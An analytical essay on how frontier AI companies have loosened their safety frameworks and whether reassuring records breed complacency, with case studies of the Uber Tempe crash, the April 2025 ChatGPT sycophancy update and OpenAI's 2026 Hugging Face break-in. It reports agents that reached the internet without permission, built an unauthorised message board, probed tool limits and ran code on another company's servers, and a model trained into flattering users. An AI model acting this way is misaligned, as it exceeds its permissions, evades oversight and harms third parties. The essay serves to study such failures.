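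The two kinds of evidence probably overlap somewhat, because if earlier models also hid their misalignment, Anthropic's experience with them and its new assessment would look good for the same reason. Experience with earlier models also accumulates during quiet periods, and Littlewood and Strigini's analysis suggests that such evidence should add only limited confidence about the next model. Anthropic acknowledges in its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow. Readers can at least see which claims the argument depends on and challenge them one at a time, which they couldn't do if the company simply announced that the model was safe.

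### Companies that mark their own work

In all three frameworks, the company that wants to release a model also tests it, interprets the results and decides whether to release it. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its safety group. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate, and the officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means.

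Outside review partly reduces the problem. Anthropic must get an external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The Trust can ask for a review at other times and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers can publish their disagreements. But they receive the report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, within a week of when it goes to the board and the Trust. They then have 30 days to comment, so a critical review could arrive after a release, too late to stop it, though it could still embarrass the company. Anthropic wants to work towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust see the report.

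The company also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures. This check would catch a missing report, but not a wrong conclusion in a complete one.

OpenAI has begun to let outside assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first. They work on site in a secure environment, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. The difference matters for complacency because an assessor who sees only selected material may miss failures that nobody inside was looking for.

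### How outside researchers rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without new ideas.

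Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. Without a stated tolerance, a company can wait until it sees the results to decide how much risk is acceptable, which makes it much easier to lower a standard without appearing to.

The scores measure written policies, not what companies do, and they depend on the judgement that practices from industries such as aviation are suitable for AI. Several companies have also changed their rules since they were scored. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called flexibility the fundamental principle of the new version. A more flexible policy can describe risks better but bind the company less, so a higher score would not necessarily mean a stronger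 gate.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined a single framework much more closely in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They classified what the document demands, encourages, discourages or allows, and compared its coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that it calls for evaluating only a small minority of those risks, encourages OpenAI to deploy models with what they call "Medium" ability to cause severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

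The narrow coverage is partly deliberate, since OpenAI wrote the framework for severe risks and has other policies for many lesser harms. The finding about the chief executive is more serious, and it fits the rule that leadership can reject the safety group's advice. In 2026 OpenAI paused training and held back GPT-6.1, although this reading of the framework did not require it to do so. Its leaders could make the opposite choice next time without breaking the framework.

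## How AI labs' thresholds have changed, and why

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all done since 2023. Most of their revisions loosened some rules while tightening others.

The labs' first safety policies set fairly simple limits. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models improved faster than it could add the matching safeguards (quoted by thezvi). In December, OpenAI (2023) began to rate models from low to critical risk in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. With safeguards in place, a model had to rate medium or lower to be released, and high or lower to be developed further. OpenAI called its estimates of these levels speculative and expected to refine them, so some later changes were likely.

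The table lists the main revisions since then and the reasons the companies gave for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes a change log for earlier versions of the policy.

| Date and version | What loosened | What tightened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | Six months between full tests instead of three; a broader escape clause | A threshold for AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Detailed rules went out of date, and frequent testing left little time to improve the tests |
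| February and September 2025, Google DeepMind 2 and 3 | Some safeguards may depend on what other developers do | Coverage of manipulation, misalignment and large internal deployments | Some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them; lessons from earlier versions |
| March 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | No promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
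| April 2025, OpenAI 2 | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system; persuasion is no longer a tracked risk | Separate reports on safeguards | A rival's release could change the overall risk |
| May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | The security standard excludes more insiders | Nothing | Insider theft adds little to the risks at this level |
| February 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | No implied promise to pause; stronger security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Risk Reports, a public safety roadmap and a sabotage threshold | One company cannot keep the total risk low by itself |
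| April to July 2026, Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | A narrower definition of faster AI progress | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Clearer wording and a closer match to the threats |

### Rules that changed as they became hard to meet

After its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to give the sixfold safety buffer it had promised. In the next version it doubled the interval between full tests and dropped the fixed buffer. This resembles the eroding goals that Marais and Leveson describe, where an organisation that misses a target lowers it. But Anthropic had a reasonable explanation. Staff had used the extra three days to get better at drawing out the model's abilities, and the three-month cycle had led them to prioritise frequent testing over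 the improvements their tests needed.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for models that could help novices make weapons. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not require protection against were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. The new version did not require protection against any sophisticated insider or anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its filters than by obtaining a stolen copy, and that few employees would be able to steal one.

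Anthropic put that standard into effect the same month, so it had narrowed the rule just before having to meet it. A company may not discover that a rule is badly designed until it prepares to apply it, which is also when it learns how burdensome the rule will be. The timing therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic narrowed the rule to fix a flaw or to make it easier to meet.

### Escape clauses

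Anthropic's policy always allowed it to loosen its restrictions in some circumstances, but the conditions became easier to meet. GovAI traces the change. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen them in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. From 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

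OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. It says OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

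All three clauses rest on marginal risk, the amount one company adds to a danger that would exist anyway. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one. If a single company adds strong safeguards, the attacker can use another company's model, so the risk hardly changes. Each company can truthfully say its safeguards achieve little by themselves, although safeguards at all five would stop the attack.

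The argument is weaker for misalignment, because each company's model may be a separate source of danger. If each of five models independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 4.9%. If one company stopped and the other four continued, that chance would fall to about 3.9%.

### What version 3.0 changed

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that description. GovAI explains that Anthropic also changed its default plan for future models. It had planned strong safeguards that it might weaken if competitors did not match them, but it now plans weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

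RAND's Security Level 4 is a standard meant to stop states from stealing the files that make up a trained model. Anthropic still thinks developers will need roughly that level of security once AI can automate research. However, it now recommends this to the whole industry and does not promise to reach it alone. It plans to keep its existing protections and pursue ambitious security research projects.

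Anthropic also replaced a threshold that it was finding hard to apply. Under the old policy, a model reached the first AI research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with one that a model would reach if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

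That definition soon changed too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compares progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 then excluded the case in which AI only makes up for slower human research. That case might not have crossed the threshold under version 3.1 either, because the trend also had to be capable of leading to even faster progress. Still, an outsider judging whether Anthropic was close to its threshold would have needed a different calculation in July than in April.

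Version 3.0 also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and removed references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but not as a formal category. GovAI found no explanation and suggests that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Later in the year, cybersecurity tests led to the incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems or targeted an uninvolved person. None was a catastrophe, so they do not prove the omission wrong, but they make the lack of an explanation harder to defend.

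In return, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally, and a public roadmap of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower them simply because it has missed them, which is a direct but weak guard against eroding goals. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that clearly works better and costs no more to implement.

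### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, which it calls a collective action problem. The careful company would also no longer be able to do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argues that the old policy created bad incentives. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic into very costly safeguards or a long pause, so the company had a reason to keep finding that its models had not crossed it. The schemes that reward workers for reporting the fewest injuries have the same flaw. An incentive like this could keep models from ever seeming to reach the threshold, which would be another stable, reassuring indicator.

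Removing the penalty should make it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission also has fewer consequences. Anthropic could conclude in a Risk Report that the risk was unacceptably high across the industry and still justify going ahead. Outsiders would have better information, but they would have to create the pressure to stop.

Karnofsky also objects to rigid promises more generally. He thinks companies know too little about future AI to choose commitments they won't regret, and he points out that the strongest security level in RAND's scheme is not currently possible. This objection is strongest against detailed technical requirements, since a promise that nobody can keep protects no one, but Anthropic could have kept some simpler duties. GovAI suggests a minimum level of staffing for safety goals, or board approval before the release of any model above a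 certain capability.

### A mixed verdict and a charge of broken promises

Two GovAI writers first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed that it would then fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the third option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

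They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while a candid report may not. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without publishing the new reports. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first.

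thezvi puts more weight on trust. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, rebuked a critic who thought the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, and quoted the promise in reply. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. thezvi argues that such assurances influenced people's decisions about whether to support Anthropic. The 2024 escape clause also applied only if a competitor reached a threshold first, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic can be the first to cross.

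Anthropic can answer that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Hubinger says his comment described where the lines were and did not promise that they would never move. But Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, concedes that much of the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far firmer than they were. He says this showed poor judgement and includes himself among those at fault.

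The two sides disagree less about whether to change the policy than their argument suggests. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wants the company held to account for having made the promise. Thomas considers the new version a substantial improvement but felt something like grief for the spirit of the first.

Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise was competition. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Nobody in this dispute claims that Anthropic dropped the promise because its models had proved safe, and the company did not argue that the future risks had shrunk. Dropping the promise was therefore an early relaxation, but the stated reason is not evidence of complacency.

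The new policy could still make complacency easier. Chris Painter of METR told a reporter he was concerned about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold makes people stop and look at a particular time. If Anthropic instead weighs risks and benefits in a report every few months, it may accept slightly more risk each time, much as the owner of the overloaded machine accepted each 5% increase.

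### An outside panel's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached dangerous levels. Some made their pledges conditional on what competitors do. Seven experts graded nine companies, using evidence collected up to June 3. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have a durable alternative.

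In the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Anthropic also received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B−, although the institute recommended that it reverse its retreat on pausing. Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in the previous edition, published seven months earlier, before the major rewrite of its framework. OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ to a C.

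Anthropic's unchanged grade, like a flat incident count, can hide changes. It combines the experts' judgements of six areas, so better reporting can offset a weaker promise to stop. The panel's written criticism is more informative than its grades here. The reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies were planning to release new systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

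The institute's president, Max Tegmark, publicly mocked Anthropic's change of policy, and several panel members have long argued for much tighter control of AI, so the institute is not neutral. But the companies' own documents confirm the central finding about Anthropic and OpenAI. The index also came too early to cover the Hugging Face break-in, after which OpenAI paused some training and tightened its controls.

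### Learning or drift

Barkett and colleagues draw on Vaughan's theory of how organisations come to accept danger and identify four mechanisms they think are at work in AI companies.

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who want to delay a release have to prove that it is dangerous.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
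- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from reaching the people who make decisions, simply because safety staff, product staff and executives work in separate groups.
- Independent oversight erodes as overseers come to depend on the companies for access and expertise.

Only false assurance is complacency in the sense of relying too heavily on a record with few incidents. Production pressure can lead people to take a risk they fully understand. Secrecy and weak oversight can let either problem go uncorrected. An AI company could therefore drift towards an accident without anyone becoming complacent.

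The published revisions are consistent with either learning or drift, so Barkett and colleagues proposed checking whether the revisions follow safety information or competitors' moves. They also expect learning to make the thresholds more detailed or stronger, and drift to make procedures more permissive and build competitors' behaviour more permanently into the rules.

The wording in the table matches both predictions. Competition appeared only in an emergency clause in Anthropic's first policy, but it was the main reason for the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic's procedures also became more permissive, with fewer fixed tests and longer intervals. Yet Anthropic added a threshold for state weapons programmes in 2025, and Google DeepMind extended its framework to manipulation and misalignment. Version 2.0 contained both kinds of change in a single revision.

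The timing of a revision is even harder to interpret. Anthropic cited competition as its reason for version 3.0 but did not name a competitor's action that prompted it. Thomas says that staff were discussing something similar as early as January 2025, 13 months before publication, so the latest rival launch before publication probably did not prompt the revision.

Such coincidences should be common. Suppose competitors release major models at random times, on average once a month. The chance that at least one release falls in the month before any given revision is

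1 − *e*⁻¹ ≈ 63%

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. Even if competitors had no influence on these revisions, about five would have come within a month after a rival's release by chance. Safety findings also appear often, so a researcher could find one before most revisions too.

The test works better when a company names a specific cause and its actions are consistent with that cause. OpenAI introduced new controls in August 2026 after a break-in and preliminary evidence of dangerous cyber abilities, which is consistent with learning. Version 3.0 and OpenAI's clause about rivals are consistent with competitive pressure, based on the companies' own explanations. Anthropic's narrower rule on insiders falls between the two because the company gave a safety argument but cited no new finding.

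Labs have revised some rules because they had trouble complying with them, a cause the test leaves out. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after missing a deadline, and replaced a research threshold after it became hard to show that a model was still below it. Neither change depended on a rival's launch or a new discovery about safety. An outsider could judge such changes by whether the new rule could still have stopped a model that the old one would have stopped. The new research threshold applies only to much more capable models, so it is looser by that standard, even if it is easier to justify.

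The test cannot rule out complacency either. A company is unlikely to write that it relaxed a rule because nothing had gone wrong, so the absence of that reason from the table is weak evidence against complacency. Complacency and competition could also act together, since executives who have never seen an AI catastrophe may find it easier to accept that falling behind a rival is the greater danger. Minutes of the meetings where they approved each revision would be much better evidence than the published change logs.

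### Alarm inside the companies

Some people inside the companies clearly do not feel increasingly safe, which is some evidence against complacency being the main cause. Barkett and colleagues list public departures by safety and governance researchers between 2024 and 2026, and cite a February 2026 news report about employees leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI amid safety concerns. They also acknowledge that people working on AI are much more aware of this kind of danger than staff at NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

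David Krueger, another member of the Future of Life Institute's panel, said that the companies were "starting to get anxious" about losing control of AI, and welcomed their chief executives' recent gestures towards a coordinated slowdown. An executive who calls for everyone to slow down while continuing to compete is behaving as the collective action argument predicts. Simple complacency does not easily explain this behaviour, although a company gives up little by calling for a joint slowdown until others accept it.

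Alarm among staff is weaker evidence about the organisation as a whole. Roger Boisjoly was alarmed about the shuttle's seals six months before *Challenger* was lost, and NASA launched anyway. When worried employees resign in protest, the remaining workforce may be more relaxed. Those who speak publicly are also not a random sample, since employees who think everything is fine have little reason to say so.

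According to Barkett and colleagues, several former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, describe standards slipping as companies deployed one model after another and nothing visibly went wrong. Their accounts are direct testimony of complacency, although all three left OpenAI by 2024 and may have judged it harshly. Some people in a company can be frightened while others are reassured by the same lack of visible problems, and what the company does depends on which of them make the decisions.

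### Who should set the thresholds

In 2025, before any of the 2026 revisions, Khlaaf and Myers West objected that AI companies were choosing their own thresholds. They argued that the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, drawing on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people already accept in everyday life.

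Older safety-critical industries also set numerical targets for individual safeguards, which AI companies' thresholds rarely include. One widely used scale allows a safeguard at the lowest level to fail between one in 100 and one in ten of the times it is needed, and a safeguard at the highest level to fail no more than once in 10,000. The chatbot filters in the earlier example missed one attack in 20, so they would reach only the lowest level.

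Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how companies use safety cases. Traditionally, someone first sets a target for acceptable risk, and engineers then write a safety case to show that the system meets it. They criticise Google DeepMind for using a safety case to help choose the target. A company that sets the target while writing the safety case can settle on whatever level of safety it can demonstrate.

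The safety index gives some support to the worry about military AI. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

Numerical targets would be hard to apply to the most capable models. Attackers change their methods when a filter blocks them, so the filter's past failure rate may not predict its future one, and testers cannot measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. A precise target could therefore create false confidence. The public could still decide how much risk to accept, and who has to prove that a system meets that limit, before engineers can measure every part of the risk.

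Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion from its argument about competition. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it says that outside bodies, ideally backed by regulation, should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

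## Cases in which reassuring results came before a failure

Change logs seldom record what people believed when they loosened a safeguard. Accident investigations and companies' own post-mortems are more informative because they reconstruct what people knew at the time and who decided to carry on. Such accounts exist for a fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, a ChatGPT update in 2025 and the break-in at Hugging Face in 2026. There is less evidence about companies gradually giving AI agents more access to money and data, a drift that may still be under way.

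### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, called the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also covers Uber's decisions in the year before the crash.

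Uber's record looked fairly good before the Tempe crash. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Over the previous 18 months, they had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two, a passer-by vandalised it. In the other two, the test car hit a bent post and a parked car. The operator in the Tempe crash had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. She had never been reprimanded and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

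This record was very weak evidence about the risk of deaths. Even if each of the 50,000 trips had been ten miles long, they would have totaled half a million miles, less than 0.2% of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed. The record also reflected the work of the operators, who were there to take over when the software got into difficulty.

The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to take over.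 Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The design therefore relied heavily on an attentive operator. In September and October 2017, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two, one watching the road and the other noting unusual events on a laptop, to one. Uber gave the remaining operator a tablet for the notes, and said that using one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made note-taking simpler. But it concluded that the switch to one operator left that person with more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet, and removed somebody who might have spotted a hazard or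 reminded the operator to watch the road.

Uber had cameras facing the operators of its self-driving test cars but rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone had reported a possible breach of its ban on phones. It could not tell investigators how often it had checked. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the ban, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Those 18 could have been nearly all the offenders or a small fraction. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash. On that trip, her account with a video service was streaming a television programme, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards her phone. If she had been watching the road, she would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react.

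Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving division, emailed executives a much less reassuring account. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, quotes the email as saying that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". That would be about 14 cases in a month, whereas Uber's list of 37 incidents averages about two a month. The list covers only cars that were driving themselves, which might explain part of the difference. Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* adds that Miller described a car driving along the pavement until its operator stepped in late, and that senior staff ignored the incident for days. Miller also asked for two operators in every car.

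The email gave executives a clear warning, but only five days before the crash, which left little time to act. It does not show what they knew when they removed the second operator five months earlier. Uber said it made that change to run more cars, which sounds more like pressure to test faster than complacency about the record. The NTSB does find complacency in the operator's behaviour, and faults Uber for not recognising or guarding against that risk. But she was watching television while supervising the car, which is a more deliberate lapse than gradual inattention. Without video of her earlier trips, it is hard to know whether 73 uneventful circuits had made her careless or whether she had seldom paid attention.

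Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, left Volvo's emergency braking on and limited the cars to 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop. It installed cameras that sound a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. It also created a separate safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, another developer has since acquired the division, and in April 2024 the board closed its recommendation to complete a full safety management system.

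### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI has explained fairly openly why it trusted a set of favourable results, whereas Uber's managers left no clear statement of how they interpreted their safety record. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

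OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests of the update generally looked good before its release. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. However, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically mention sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

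OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Within two days, users' reactions and the company's monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began to restore the previous version the next day.

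The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. One of its measures was how often users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI had also begun to use those ratings as a reward in training, and it thinks this probably helped make the model more sycophantic. Because users tend to give better ratings to a model that pleases them, sycophancy could have improved the result that OpenAI relied on.

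A simple calculation shows how much weight the testers' unease might have deserved. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural problem, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. The chance that an update which makes them uneasy is bad is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%

A favourable A/B test should hardly reduce the 23% chance of a serious fault if a sycophantic model would pass the test anyway. A chance that high would justify at least a short delay to find out what was bothering the testers. But these numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about nearly all of them, their unease was weak evidence of a fault.

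The checks had also not kept up with how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Meanwhile, OpenAI was seeing more people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

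OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release. It promised to block releases based on testers' impressions alone if necessary, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates before release. The new rule still depends on someone being willing to act on an impression, but the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests that problems with a model's behaviour can now delay a major release.

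### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

People at OpenAI noticed signs of trouble several times in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking part in tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI had not permitted them to reach the internet or, in most cases, to communicate with one another.

The calendar below combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with three news reports. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* covers the June alert, CyberScoop gives the date the evaluations resumed, and Fortune (2026) covers the days around the public disclosure.

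| Date | What people noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The tests continued |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff judged that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy activity by the agents put an internal service out of action | OpenAI opened a security incident and fixed the weaknesses it had identified |
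| July 7 | The known weaknesses had been dealt with | OpenAI resumed the evaluations |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–21 | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI began to stop the tests, told Hugging Face and made its role public |

By July 8, a day after the evaluations resumed, agents had regained access to the internet and rebuilt their message board. The main attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Axios reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

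The July fix was partial because OpenAI had not understood the whole problem. The people leading the response dealt with a security fault in one service. OpenAI says they did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant, although another team had seen both kinds of forbidden behaviour in late May. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the agents' messages.

This is direct evidence that warnings did not reach the people who needed them. If the leaders had known what colleagues saw in May, they might well have kept the evaluations closed for longer. OpenAI's own list of the incident's causes includes weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings.

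Complacency is a less well-supported explanation, but it could have contributed to the June decision. The on-call staff knew about the message board, because they had traced the alert to it. They may have become used to odd behaviour in hacking tests, where agents are supposed to look for weaknesses. They may also have been unsure whether they had the authority to stop a run, or wanted to avoid delaying the research. OpenAI has not explained their reasoning. It would also help to know how many similar alerts came in that month, since a team that handles dozens of harmless ones each week could reasonably misjudge another.

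OpenAI's public summary says that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while its technical report says "could have", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The summary's wording is the stronger admission, because it implies that people ought to have acted on what they saw at the time, not just that they could have.

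Two gaps in OpenAI's safeguards made the quiet periods between warnings less meaningful. The company used automated monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The evaluations also lacked many of the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made the model less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Good behaviour in the public product was therefore a poor guide to how the same model might behave in an internal test.

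OpenAI also reviewed earlier training and found that misbehaviour had been increasing before the break-in. As one training run went on, the agents increasingly searched for hidden files, probed the limits of their tools and shared data through unauthorised channels. Training sometimes rewarded them for this. The risk was therefore probably rising for some time before any harm reached another company.

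Since the incident, OpenAI has said it is writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These rules address the May and July failures quite directly. They would also address the June failure if staff were unsure of their authority, but would help less if staff understood the situation and thought it was minor. EU law may also have a gap. The Next Web points out that the duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, but the model mainly responsible for the break-in was for internal research only.

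Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, compared this and other AI incidents of 2026 with 11 groups of theories, mostly about crime and rule-breaking. Research on organisational deviance and safety, including Vaughan's and Rasmussen's work, was among the three groups that fitted best. Based on this research, they recommend better escalation and equal safeguards for internal and public systems, which correspond to the two main weaknesses at OpenAI. They say their study tests whether the theories plausibly apply, not what caused the incidents. It covers only incidents that became public, so it cannot show how often staff at AI companies notice a warning and deal with it properly.

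### Giving agents more access

The Uber and OpenAI cases became clear only after something had gone wrong. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, whom Willison quotes at length, argues that a similar failure is building up around prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to hijack an AI agent. He says companies increasingly let a language model's output trigger important actions, even though the model can't be relied on to follow its instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Because this goes well most of the time, companies become less careful or drop human checks. Rehberger thinks they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

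The absence of losses could have a simple economic explanation. An attack is worth attempting only if

chance of success × money within reach > cost of the attempt

Suppose each attempt to attack an AI agent costs $20 and one in 1,000 works. An attacker who wants to make money will ignore any agent that controls less than $20,000. A company could therefore raise its agent's spending limit from $50 to $10,000 in several steps without seeing an attack. It would have learned nothing about whether the agent could resist one, even though each quiet period would seem to support the next increase.

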